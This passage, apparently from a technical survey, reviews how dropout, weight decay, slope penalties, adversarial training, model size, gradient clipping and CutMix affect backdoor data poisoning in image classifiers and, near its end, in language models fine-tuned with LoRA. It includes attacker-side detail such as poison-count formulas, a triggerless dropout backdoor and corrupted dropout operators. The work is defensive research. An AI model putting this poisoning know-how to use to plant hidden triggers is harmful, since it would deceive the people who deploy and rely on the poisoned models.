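Apart from the trigger, a poisoned frog image still looks like a frog. If the other weights give such images an average score of −1, the gap to the label +1 is 2, and the trigger raises the score by twice the output in the formula. At q = 0.5, the 3 × 3 patch raises the average score to +0.8, but a single pixel raises it only to 0, the decision boundary. With the other weights held fixed, a patch can flip the average poisoned image only if k is greater than (1 − q)/q, no matter how many images the attacker poisons.

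**Weight decay.** Most training recipes that use dropout also use some weight decay. Adding a ridge penalty to the calculation gives

$$\text{output} = \frac{k}{k + \frac{1-q}{q} + \frac{n\lambda}{m a^2}}$$

The dropout term sets the plateau and the ridge term determines how much poison the attacker needs to approach it.

**Clean pixels that aren't zero.** The corner of a photograph is rarely black. Suppose the k pixels vary in clean images around an average of zero, with mean square s², and have nothing to do with the class. The clean images then resist the trigger weights even without a penalty, and the number of poisons matters again. If the pixels vary independently of one another, the output is

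$$\frac{k}{k + \frac{1-q}{q} + \frac{n s^2}{q\,m a^2}}$$

Dropout now also raises the number of poisons needed to reach half of the plateau, by a factor of up to 1/q. For nine pixels at q = 0.5, the factor is 1.8. If the pixels all rise and fall together, it is exactly 1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the true factor for a small patch is probably closer to 1 than to 2.

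### The plateau depends on the loss

The example's biggest simplification is the squared loss. Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. The squared loss penalises scores above 1 as well as below it, so a trigger weight that is right when few pixels survive dropout is too large when many do. The logistic loss never penalises a score for being too far towards the label. Whichever pixels survive, a larger trigger weight lowers the loss on poisoned images or leaves it unchanged, and it doesn't affect clean images, where the trigger pixels are zero. So dropout alone doesn't limit the weight, even for a one-pixel trigger, and the weight keeps growing until training ends or weight decay balances the growth.

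Wager and colleagues reach a related conclusion from an approximate formula for the dropout penalty in logistic regression:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class +1 for example i. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is largest when the model is undecided and approaches zero as it becomes confident, so a large weight adds to the penalty only on examples where its feature is present and the prediction is uncertain. They argue that dropout should therefore be better than ridge at learning rare but highly discriminative features. A backdoor trigger is both rare and highly discriminative.

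They tested the idea in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They trained on 75 examples with either ridge regularization or dropout, each tuned to its best setting, and averaged the results over 100 runs. On test examples where some of the useful features were active, accuracy was 66% with ridge regularization and 73% with dropout. The simulation had no poisoned data, but it suggests that replacing a ridge penalty with dropout could make a rare trigger easier to learn.

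They add that dropout favours a rare feature only if it works together with other features to produce confident predictions. When the attacker has changed the labels, the rest of a poisoned image points to its original class, so the trigger's pixels can work only with one another. In a clean-label attack, the rest of the image supports the attacker's label, so the dropout penalty on the trigger is small, but the trigger also adds little to the prediction.

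### Training with dropout on poisoned data

Few published studies vary the dropout rate when training poisoned image networks. One reason is probably that most backdoor studies use standard ResNets, which have no dropout layers.

The closest result comes second-hand from a survey, *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023). It describes a defence that applies dropout during training in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and a server combines their models. Past a turning point, backdoor accuracy drops quickly while clean accuracy stays high, and the survey reports that the attack success rate fell to zero. The defender finds this point by planting their own backdoors and measuring both accuracies. It is unclear whether a setting tuned on the defender's trigger would stop a different one. The experiment had only ten participants,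 whose data all came from the same distribution, and the survey warns that the defence might do worse in more realistic conditions.

If that result holds up, it conflicts with the k-pixel example, where dropout does almost nothing to a patch of ordinary size. Dropout on a network's hidden units, unlike dropout on the inputs of a linear model, can for example disrupt a trigger detector while the network is still forming it. In this setting, k counts the hidden units that respond to the trigger, and training can change it. The formula suggests that dropout should increase k, making the network store the trigger more redundantly, because at q = 0.5 spreading the trigger over nine units instead of one raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9.

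Other training settings do matter in federated learning. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) found that when honest participants cut their batch size from 128 to 32, the highest backdoor accuracy that four attacks could reach fell by 4 to 45 percentage points. Changing the weight decay had relatively little effect on clean or backdoor accuracy. A sweep of dropout under the same conditions would show whether its effect is closer to that of batch size or weight decay.

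Experiments on random labels offer indirect evidence. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that regularizers, especially dropout, control how fast networks memorise. But *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks could still fit randomly labelled MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with dropout of 0.5 on all their fully connected layers. No shared pattern predicts random labels, so the network has to learn each image separately. A trigger is one pattern repeated in every poisoned image, which should be much easier to learn. If dropout at the usual strength can't stop a network from memorising random labels, it probably can't stop it from learning a trigger.

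Slower memorisation could even help the attacker. A network can fit a poisoned frog image labelled "airplane" by memorising that image, which doesn't help the attacker, or by learning the white square, which works on every image. If dropout slows memorisation, the network may rely more on the square. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Dropping 95% of a finished network's features

There is better evidence on dropout applied after training. Li, Zhang and Ma (2024), in *BeniFul*, trained backdoored ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, poisoning 10% of the training data by default. They then randomly removed a share of the outputs of the last residual block, which feeds the final classification layer, and measured clean accuracy and attack success. The attacks were BadNets, which adds a corner patch; AdvDoor, which adds a perturbation computed to fool a clean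 model; and WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image.

| Outputs dropped | Clean accuracy | BadNets success | AdvDoor success | WaNet success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 65.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 55.3% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 33.4% | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

With 95% of its outputs dropped, the network loses more than half of its clean accuracy, but the backdoors still work more than 90% of the time.

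Li, Zhang and Ma take this as some indication that the network's features for triggered inputs are sparse. If "sparse" means that a few units hold the trigger, the measurements suggest the opposite, because random deletion would soon destroy a rule that depended on a few particular units. Suppose that k units each carry enough of the signal for the attack to work, so that it fails only when dropout removes all of them. At 95% dropout, the failure rate would be 0.95 to the power k, or 60% for ten units. The measured failure rate for BadNets is 5.7%, which corresponds to about 56 units. The 0.4% failure rate at 90% dropout corresponds to about 52. The real network surely doesn't work this simply, but the estimate suggests that many units carry the trigger and that a small random subset of them is enough for the attack to work.

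The strength of the trigger's signal matters too. On a clean CIFAR-100 image, the model may score the correct class only slightly above the runner-up (maple over oak, for example), and the noise from dropout can reverse that order. If the trigger raises the target class's score far above every other class's, the same noise won't change the prediction. The experiment can't distinguish a widely spread signal from a very strong one.

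Li, Zhang and Ma got a similar result with fine-pruning, a defence that removes units and then briefly retrains the model on clean data. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the average success of five attacks only from 99.2% to 84.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.0%. Fine-pruning relies on backdoor inputs and clean inputs activating different neurons. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) found that whether they do depends on how the model was trained. Varying settings such as the learning rate, batch size and optimizer produced backdoored networks whose backdoor neurons also responded to clean inputs, and fine-pruning failed on these networks. The redundancy in one ResNet-34 may therefore not occur in every network.

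### The default class under heavy dropout

Attack success under heavy dropout may overstate how well the trigger still works. If a damaged network tends to predict the target class whatever the input, triggered images will count as successes even when the trigger has no effect.

In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks without dropout on CIFAR-10 data with 10% poison, then applied dropout throughout the trained networks. At a suitable dropout rate, the predicted class changed for about 80% of clean images, almost always to the attacker's target class. It hardly ever changed for triggered images. In a network trained on clean data, about 60% of the training images whose predictions changed also moved to a single class, class 3. Heavy dropout therefore seems to reveal a default class in any network, and poisoning CIFAR-10 makes the attacker's target the default.

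On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, most of the clean images that changed went to a class other than the target, though some still went to the target. CIFAR-100 lies between the two in number of classes, but *BeniFul* doesn't report what share of clean images got the target label under dropout. With 95% of outputs dropped, the network still classified 33.4% of clean images correctly, so at most about two thirds of the images from other classes could have gone to the target. BadNets succeeded on 94.3% of triggered images, so the trigger itself accounts for at least 27 points of that, and probably many more.

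Li, Chen and colleagues use the difference to detect poisoned training images. Their method compares the network's confidence in its original prediction with and without dropout, and flags images whose confidence barely falls. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught 99.4% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 92.9% and 12.1%. Dropout helps to find the poisoned images here, but it doesn't remove the backdoor. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that detection gets somewhat worse when less of the training data is poisoned because the network has a less robust path from the trigger to the target class.

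### Dropout as the trigger

An attacker who controls the training code can also use dropout to activate a backdoor. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, chose one neuron in the second-to-last layer. On a random subset of training batches, they switched that neuron off and changed the labels to the target class. After training, they left dropout on at a rate of 0.1%, so any unmodified input gets the target label whenever dropout removes the neuron. The attacker repeats the query until this happens. The chance that at least one of 2,500 queries works is 92% in theory (1 − 0.999^2500), and they measured about the same on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2%. An attacker who can fix the random seed can predict which query will work.

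*Dropout Attacks* (2023) describes sabotage without a trigger. A corrupted dropout operator chooses which units to drop instead of dropping them at random, and its outputs look like those of ordinary dropout. In a 16-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-100, this cut precision on the victim class (the share of images given that label that belong to it) from 81.7% to 47.1%. The attack requires no poisoned training data, so checking the dataset would not find it.

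## Do stiffer or smaller models resist triggers?

Ridge penalties, weight decay and dropout act on a model's weights and units, so they change its response to a trigger only indirectly. A stiffness constraint directly limits how far the output can move when the input changes slightly. In a simple model, stiffness multiplies the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs for a faint trigger but does little against a bold one. Results from image networks roughly match this, but making a network stiff enough to stop a small patch usually lowers clean accuracy by ten points or more. The evidence on smaller models is thinner and more mixed.

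### How far one label reaches

Kernel regression makes stiffness adjustable through a single number, the length scale ℓ:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Cinà and colleagues used an RBF kernel in their experiments. It gives two images a similarity of 0.61 when they are one length scale ℓ apart and about 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart, so a longer length scale makes the kernel wider. Cinà and colleagues did not measure how much extra poison an attacker would need to overcome a wide kernel.

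A small example gives the amount. Suppose the training set contains N nearly identical frogs labelled −1, and the attacker adds m copies that carry a trigger of strength α and the label +1. The similarity between a frog and its triggered copy is s = exp(−α²/2ℓ²). In kernel ridge regression nλ times each coefficient equals that example's remaining error, which gives one linear equation for the frogs and one for the poisons. Solving them, the score of a triggered frog is positive when

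$$m > \frac{s\, n\lambda}{1 - s^2 + n\lambda/N}$$

With N = 5,000, the attacker needs about this many poisons:

| Length scale | nλ = 5 | nλ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ = α | 5 | 47 |
| ℓ = 2α | 20 | 191 |
| ℓ = 4α | 79 | 687 |
| ℓ = 8α | 301 | 1,945 |
| No limit | 5,000 | 5,000 |

When the penalty is light, doubling the length scale roughly quadruples the number of poisons the attacker needs, because triggered frogs become more similar to clean ones. At ℓ = 8α the two are 99% similar, so thousands of clean frogs labelled −1 pull a triggered frog's score down. The increase stops when the model can no longer tell the two apart, and the attacker then needs as many poisons as there are clean frogs.

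With no ridge penalty (λ = 0), the formula gives zero, and one poisoned example is enough at any length scale, as in Hayase and Oh's analysis. Stiffness of this kind makes a ridge penalty more effective but can't replace it.

Only the ratio of the length scale ℓ to the trigger strength α matters, so making the trigger four times stronger cancels the effect of making the length scale four times longer. The defender can't lengthen ℓ indefinitely, because the model still has to separate real classes, which are also finite distances apart.

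A long length scale ℓ protects against triggers because clean images become near-copies of the poisons too. Granziol's *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* gives a different reason, arguing that it becomes harder for a triggered test image to count as a near-copy. But a near-copy is an image whose distance from the poisons is much smaller than ℓ, and that condition gets easier to meet as ℓ grows.

### Penalising the slope

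Neural networks have no length scale to set, but a training penalty can discourage steep responses. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) credits the idea to Drucker and colleagues. Granziol's version is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(w;x)\big] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_x L(w;x)\rVert^2$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the input pixels and κ sets the strength.

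A penalty on the squared gradient is much larger for sharp responses than for broad ones. To raise a score from −1 to +1 over a distance of 10, a model needs an average slope of 0.2. Over a distance of 1, it needs a slope of 2, and the squared slope is 100 times larger. A small patch that has to flip the class requires the steeper slope, while distinguishing a frog from an airplane requires something closer to the gentler one.

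The same preference shows up when one splits the fitted function into waves of different frequency ω. For kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, the proof in Granziol's appendix multiplies each wave by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda/\hat k(\omega) + \kappa\,\omega^2}$$

where k̂(ω) is the kernel's own strength at that frequency. (The main text prints a variant that damps high frequencies harder still.) With κ = 0.01 and the λ term left out, a wave of frequency 1 keeps 99% of its size, one of frequency 10 keeps half, and one of frequency 100 keeps 1%. Granziol calls this a high-pass filter, but a filter that removes high frequencies is a low-pass one. For the exponential kernel above, the effect resembles a longer length scale, with ℓ² replaced by ℓ² + cκ for some constant c that depends on the data.

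The preference disappears in a linear model. The score is w·x, so its slope is w at every input, and penalising the squared slope adds κ‖w‖² to the loss. This is a ridge penalty, so the results for ridge apply with a larger λ, including the cases where a heavier penalty helps the attacker.

A network could keep a backdoor under this penalty for two reasons. First, the penalty applies only close to the training examples, as *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* also notes, so a function can stay flat around each image and change steeply in between. Second, networks are usually penalised on the slope of the loss, whereas Granziol's kernel equations use the slope of the score. With two classes and cross-entropy, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the score times 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the training label. At p = 0.99, the squared penalty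 is therefore 10,000 times smaller than it would be if it used the slope of the score. Once a network is confident about the poisoned images, the penalty does little to discourage a steep response to the trigger.

### The proved cost

Granziol proves that the penalty reduces how closely kernel regression can fit its training data. The measure is the effective degrees of freedom,

$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa) = \mathrm{tr}\big[K\,(K+\lambda I+\kappa G)^{-1}\big]$$

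where K holds the similarities between training examples and G is built from the kernel's slopes at those examples. It counts the independent patterns that the model can still fit. If a pattern has strength 1 in K, a ridge penalty of 0.1 leaves it counting as 1/1.1 = 0.91 of a free parameter, and a slope penalty that adds 1 to the denominator reduces that to 0.48. The theorem states that df always falls as κ rises, and that the training error always rises.

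Granziol describes this as an unavoidable trade-off between safety and accuracy. That claims more than the theorem proves, because a worse fit to the training data can mean better accuracy on new data. The evidence for lower accuracy on test data comes from the experiments.

According to a companion theorem, the penalty makes the model's sensitivity to the input shrink exponentially during training along every direction, and fastest along the most sensitive directions. But the proof covers only the penalty's effect on training. The poisoned examples counteract this shrinkage at every step, and the balance between the two effects depends on how many poisoned examples there are.

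### Curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Granziol trained 110-layer residual networks from scratch at poison fractions from 0.1% to 3%. The trigger is a small white L near a corner, which covers three pixels in the published code. In the main experiments, an image from outside the target class can get the trigger and a changed label on one load but not on the next, because the code makes a new choice each time it loads the image. An attacker can do this only by controlling the training pipeline. A second set of runs fixes the poisoned images in advance, as an attacker who can only tamper with the data would have to.

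On both datasets, attack success rose with the poison fraction and fell as κ increased. Every increase in κ also lowered clean accuracy. Keeping the poisoned images fixed gave similar curves with slightly lower attack success.

Random crops and flips, which most image training uses anyway, did not stop the attack on their own. Combined with the slope penalty, they meant the attacker needed a much larger poison fraction for an effective attack. It is unclear why the crops help, because the published code crops and flips each image before adding the trigger, which leaves the trigger whole and in its usual place. Yet Granziol finds traces of the trigger in varying positions when augmentation is on, which would fit adding the trigger before the crops and flips.

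Exact figures are available only for a 2% poison fraction with augmentation. The dataset must be CIFAR-10, because the accuracies are too high for this network on CIFAR-100.

| κ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
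| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

(The values of κ look enormous partly because the code averages the loss over a batch before it takes the gradient. With batches of 128, a κ of 10,000 amounts to about 78 per image.)

After 90 epochs, the heaviest penalty nearly eliminates the backdoor. Training five times longer with the same penalty brings attack success back to 70.68% and raises clean accuracy by about four points. Cinà and colleagues also found that longer fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor, but by at most 11 points.

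Granziol reads the table as evidence that longer training improves the balance between accuracy and protection, but the improvement is small. The heaviest penalty at 450 epochs and the middle one at 90 epochs both give about 79% accuracy and 71% to 72% attack success. At 82% attack success, longer training gains 1.4 points of accuracy.

Two things may explain why the backdoor returns with longer training. A longer run makes the network more confident, which weakens a penalty on the slope of the loss. It also poisons more distinct images, because the code chooses them at random on each pass. At 2% per pass, about 84% of the eligible images carry the trigger at least once in 90 epochs, and practically all do in 450. An attacker who had to fix 2% of the images in advance would not get this extra variety.

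The paper's claim that combining the penalty with augmentation produces the first known networks immune to data poisoning is therefore too strong. The combination protected a network at one poison fraction and one training length, and that network's clean accuracy was 75%, compared with 93.90% for *BackdoorBench*'s unpoisoned network.

### Stiff in which direction?

Adversarial training is another way to make a network stiff. At each step it searches for the small change to an image that raises the loss most, and trains on the changed image. For small changes, this is close to penalising the length of the input gradient.

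*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies as showing that models made robust to some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on the size and kind of image changes it allows. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch on 0.5% of the images, all from the target class and correctly labelled.

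Attack success rose as the allowed change to each pixel grew, reaching 100% at 12/255 of the pixel's range, while clean accuracy fell to about 80%. At 16/255 the backdoor vanished, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Attack success probably rose because the network can recognise a patched image by either its content or its patch. Small changes to every pixel make the content harder to use but barely alter a bold black-and-white patch, so the patch becomes the better clue.

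Training with slight geometric distortions instead of pixel changes removed the same backdoor by bending the patch out of shape, at a clean accuracy of 84%. Pixel changes worked better against a cartoon overlay on 5% of the images. Changes of only 4/255 cut attack success from 98.5% to 4.6%, while distortion training left it at about 80%. Gao and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training, which cut the average success of seven attacks to 2.4% at a clean accuracy of 81.6%.

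Stiffness protects a model against triggers made of the input changes it covers. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that contaminated 5% of the training set worked every time after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. The adversarially trained model misclassified 7% of its training set, compared with 2% without contamination. This 5-point difference matches the contamination rate, which suggests that the network did not fit the poisoned examples.

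### Spare room in a model

The same work, by Manoj and Blum, also defines a measure of how much room a model has for a backdoor. This measure, *memorization capacity*, is the largest number of separate regions outside the real data to which the model could assign any labels while still classifying every real input correctly.

If all the real data points lie on a flat tabletop, a linear classifier in three dimensions can give height any weight, because no real point has any height. An attacker who lifts a few points off the table can therefore teach the classifier to attach a label to points above it without changing how it classifies the real points. If the data fill s dimensions out of d, the capacity is at least d − s. If 100 of the 784 pixels were black in every image of a digit dataset, a linear classifier could learn at least 100 such triggers.

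A linear classifier through the origin has zero capacity when the data spread over the whole of a convex region, because every shift of the boundary changes the label of some real inputs. A more flexible model can have capacity above zero even on such data. Suppose that inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1 and that the true label switches s times along it. If the model may switch d times, its capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because singling out one isolated point takes two switches, one in and one back. With one true switch and five allowed, the attacker can have two triggers.

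Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible when the capacity for the permitted triggers is at least one, and impossible when it is zero. Here, a backdoor counts as possible only if the model fits every clean and poisoned training example. The number of poisons that guarantees success does not depend on the number of clean examples, but it grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The theorem therefore does not imply that larger models need less poison.

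This capacity doesn't take into account how large the weights would have to be. Manoj and Blum show that limiting the weights changes the answer for linear models. Suppose that every frog scores −1 or lower and every airplane +1 or higher, with the closest ones at distance γ from the boundary. This needs a weight vector of length 1/γ, and suppose the model's can't be any longer. A trigger of length γ or less then adds at most 1 to a score, so a triggered frog scores at most 0, when training requires +1. The model can't fit both the clean frogs and the poisons, so its training loss stays above zero however many poisons the attacker adds.

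If the trigger is shorter than the margin, adding more poison doesn't overcome this limit as long as the model keeps fitting the frogs, though enough poison could make it stop fitting them. An attacker can also use a longer trigger. The stuck loss is a useful warning only if the model could have fitted the clean data perfectly without the poison.

### Does a smaller network help?

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested the effect of model size on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They trained versions with different numbers of parameters on 3 million captioned images. Training hundreds of models to measure attack success was impractical, so they measured how much more similar the model's representations of two triggered images were than those of two ordinary images, in standard deviations. In their main experiment, a value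 of about five corresponded to 50% attack success.

Carlini and Terzis trained eight models per setting. Those with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. At 5 million, some runs had backdoor scores of 5.4 and others 0.3, and at 30 million, all runs scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were also more accurate, so the smallest may have resisted the backdoor because they had learned little overall. Eight runs make the variation at 5 million believable, so a defender who trained only one model of that size could have found it clean by chance.

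They also varied the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it weakened only when the dataset had 2 million images or more. Above some threshold, the number of poisoned images mattered more than their share of the dataset.

Other results on image networks are more mixed. Cinà and colleagues found ResNet18 harder to backdoor than ResNet50. *BackdoorBench* compared three architectures and found that the blended trigger worked about equally well on all of them, while the patch trigger worked best on VGG19. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), small "student" networks learned from a larger one on poisoned data. Attack success stayed high as student size fell from 11.17 to 3.01 million parameters.

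Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared NasNet with NasNet-Mobile, its small version for phones. On photographs of flowers, a black square trigger succeeded 65% of the time on the large network and 33% on the small one, whose clean accuracy was four points lower. On CIFAR-10, the same trigger succeeded 74% of the time on the large network and 67% on the small one. A faint wave pattern over the whole image succeeded more often on the small network, at 79% against 63%.

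Size thus seems to matter most when a network is barely large enough for its ordinary task, and most networks in use are much larger than that. Among language models, *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports higher attack success in larger fine-tuned code models, while *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds no effect of size in pretraining.

### Penalties on the last layers

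Truong and colleagues also tested four regularizers that act near a network's output. They fine-tuned ResNet50 on the flower photographs, with 10% of the target class (about 2% of all the data) replaced by mislabelled images carrying the black square. They trained 50 models per regularizer, ten for each of the five possible target classes.

- **Logit squeezing** adds the length of the vector of class scores to the loss, which keeps the scores small.
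- **Manifold mixup** trains the final layer on averages of two images' internal features, with labels averaged in the same proportions.
- **Contrastive loss** pulls together the features of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.
- **Soft-nearest-neighbour loss** depends on which images have similar features to one another, and on whether their labels match.

Without any of the four regularizers, the average attack success was 82%. The soft-nearest-neighbour loss reduced it to 51%, though its results varied more between runs than the others'. Contrastive loss and logit squeezing reduced it less. All three slightly lowered clean accuracy. Manifold mixup left clean accuracy unchanged and did not clearly weaken the attack. Truong and colleagues conclude that regularization usually lowers attack success but can have no effect or even raise it slightly.

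The weak effect of logit squeezing is consistent with the linear model, where shrinking every score by the same factor changes no decisions. The strong effect of the soft-nearest-neighbour loss is harder to explain. As printed, the formula rewards images for having neighbours with *different* labels. That would pull a poisoned rose, labelled as a daisy, back towards the real roses, which could plausibly help the model resist the trigger. If the formula is a misprint and the loss actually rewards matching labels, it would pull the poisoned rose towards the daisies, and the protection would be surprising.

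Even the best of the four left a trigger that worked half the time, and the test covered only one poison rate.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A defender can also limit how much each training example changes the model. Differentially private training, designed to stop models from revealing individual records, does this by shortening any example's gradient that is longer than a limit C, then adding random noise in proportion to C before updating the weights.

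Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, proposed gradient shaping as a defence because poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones. They also tested a backdoor by retraining a small network on clothing images, with white squares added to 1% of them. The poisoned gradients were much larger at first and shrank as the network learned the square.

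Their tests of the defence used other attacks, mostly ones that make the model misclassify one chosen test example without any trigger. Clipping limits how much each poison can change the model, but the attacker can compensate by adding more poisons. On a linear classifier of shopping records, tightening the clipping limit C from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43. The attack still succeeded in over 94% of cases, and the model lost about 1% of its accuracy. Adding enough noise cut the success rate to 7%, but the classifier lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

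Gao and colleagues tested clipping with noise against real triggers on CIFAR-10. Across seven attacks, it lowered average attack success from 97.2% to 75.5% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 70.7%. Attack success fell to 4.1% for a small patch with a random pattern but stayed at 99.9% for the 3 × 3 checkerboard. Part of the accuracy loss may come from replacing batch normalization, which this kind of training does not permit.

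### Cutting and mixing images

Of the measures here, only strong augmentation can weaken a backdoor and improve clean accuracy at the same time. Mixup blends two training images and averages their labels. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image into another and weights each label by its image's share of the area.

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) tested both on CIFAR-10 in *DP-InstaHide*. They added a 4 × 4 patch to images of the target class and kept the correct labels. They averaged results over 20 runs and measured success on one victim class per run.

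| Training | Clean accuracy, 10% of class patched | Attack success | Clean accuracy, whole class patched | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 45.6% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 94.4% | 23.9% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.2% | 14.1% |

Patching 10% of one class poisons 1% of the dataset, and patching the whole class poisons 10%. Under CutMix, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 10% only doubled attack success, to 14.1%. CutMix seems more likely to lower the maximum attack success than to just increase the amount of poison needed to reach the same level, although two data points aren't enough to be sure.

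Borgnia and colleagues attribute the result to CutMix often producing images of the target class without the patch. That can't fully explain it for a trigger in the corner, because a randomly sized and placed rectangle covers the corner only about one time in eight. The labels probably matter more. In mixup, a patch at 30% opacity comes with a label that is 30% truck, so the patch's opacity predicts the label exactly. In CutMix, the patch appears at full strength whether the truck fills 30% or 90% of the picture, so the network has to look at the rest of the image to predict the proportions in the label.

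If so, CutMix might do less against attacks that change the labels. In a frog image relabeled "airplane", the patch would still be the only feature that predicts the label. The two more complex attacks in the same paper also leave labels correct, and CutMix reduced their success rates from 60% to 10% and from 65% to 15%.

The size of the effect is uncertain even for the simple patch. The earlier version of the work, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), reported 23% and 36% for CutMix in the same two settings, averaged over four runs. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) points out another weakness, that CutMix can paste a complete trigger into a clean image.

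Retests from 2026 found less benefit from augmentation, though they tested other kinds. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) trained on extra images from a generative model, which weakened most existing attacks that leave labels correct, one by 14.84%. An attack designed for this setting did much better, reaching 39.91% success even on a dataset with 196 classes. In speech recognition, *GhostWord* (2026) found that standard augmentation lowered attack success slightly but did not stop the model from learning the trigger.

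### What the same protection costs

Several of these measures reduced a trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 10% or less, so we can compare the clean accuracy that remained.

| Measure | Trigger | Poison fraction | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, distortions | 3 × 3 patch | 0.5% | 100% → 3.0% | 94.8% → 84.2% |
| Random distortions | 3 × 3 patch | 0.5% | 100% → 9.9% | 94.8% → 80.5% |
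| Adversarial training, 4/255 per pixel | Cartoon overlay | 5% | 98.5% → 4.6% | 94.5% → 87.2% |
| Random pixel noise | Cartoon overlay | 5% | 98.5% → 12.5% | 94.5% → 79.4% |
| Clipping and noise | 2 × 2 random patch | 1% | 98.5% → 4.1% | 94.7% → 71.1% |
| Slope penalty, κ = 100,000, 90 epochs | Three-pixel L | 2% | Not tabulated → 6.6% | Not tabulated → 75.2% |
| CutMix | 4 × 4 patch | 1% | 45.6% → 7.0% | 94.3% → 95.1% |

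The first five rows come from Gao and colleagues, the sixth from Granziol and the last from Borgnia and colleagues. Searching for the worst distortion lowers accuracy by about four points less for the patch and eight points less for the overlay than applying random distortions, and it protects better. CutMix is the only measure that doesn't lower accuracy, but it was tested against an attack that worked less than half the time even without it.

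The other rows lose between 7 and 24 points where a comparison exists, and none shows how much extra poison would undo the protection.

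## Do the same findings hold for language models?

The findings from image networks carry over only partly to language models. Slower training and smaller updates also make triggers harder for language models to learn, and with some settings a model learns its task but not the trigger. But the largest experiments suggest that the poison budget should be measured as a number of documents rather than a share of the data, and the studies that measure it do not vary weight decay or dropout.

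### Short training and small added matrices

Language models go through two stages of training, and an attacker can poison the data used in either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens, usually in about one pass. Developers usually keep weight decay at this stage but often use little or no dropout, because a model trained on each text only once has little opportunity to memorise it. In fine-tuning, the pretrained model trains briefly on a much smaller set of examples for a particular job.

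Fine-tuning often uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

Here a is a fixed scaling constant and r is the rank, the maximum number of independent directions in the update. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and r = 16, A and B together hold 32,000 numbers, compared with the full matrix's million. The usual regularization settings are the rank, dropout on the input to A, and weight decay on A and B.

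Weight decay on the LoRA matrices A and B pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, which could help defend against poisoned fine-tuning data, but at ordinary settings it has almost no effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used a common recipe of 200 AdamW steps with a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that peaks at 0.0002 and falls to zero. Over the whole run, this decay would shrink a weight that gets no other updates by 0.02%. Shrinking it by 10% would take a decay of about 5, which is 500 times larger.

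A decay that heavy might act differently from a ridge penalty on the full matrix. For a given update ΔW = BA, the smallest possible penalty on the two factors is

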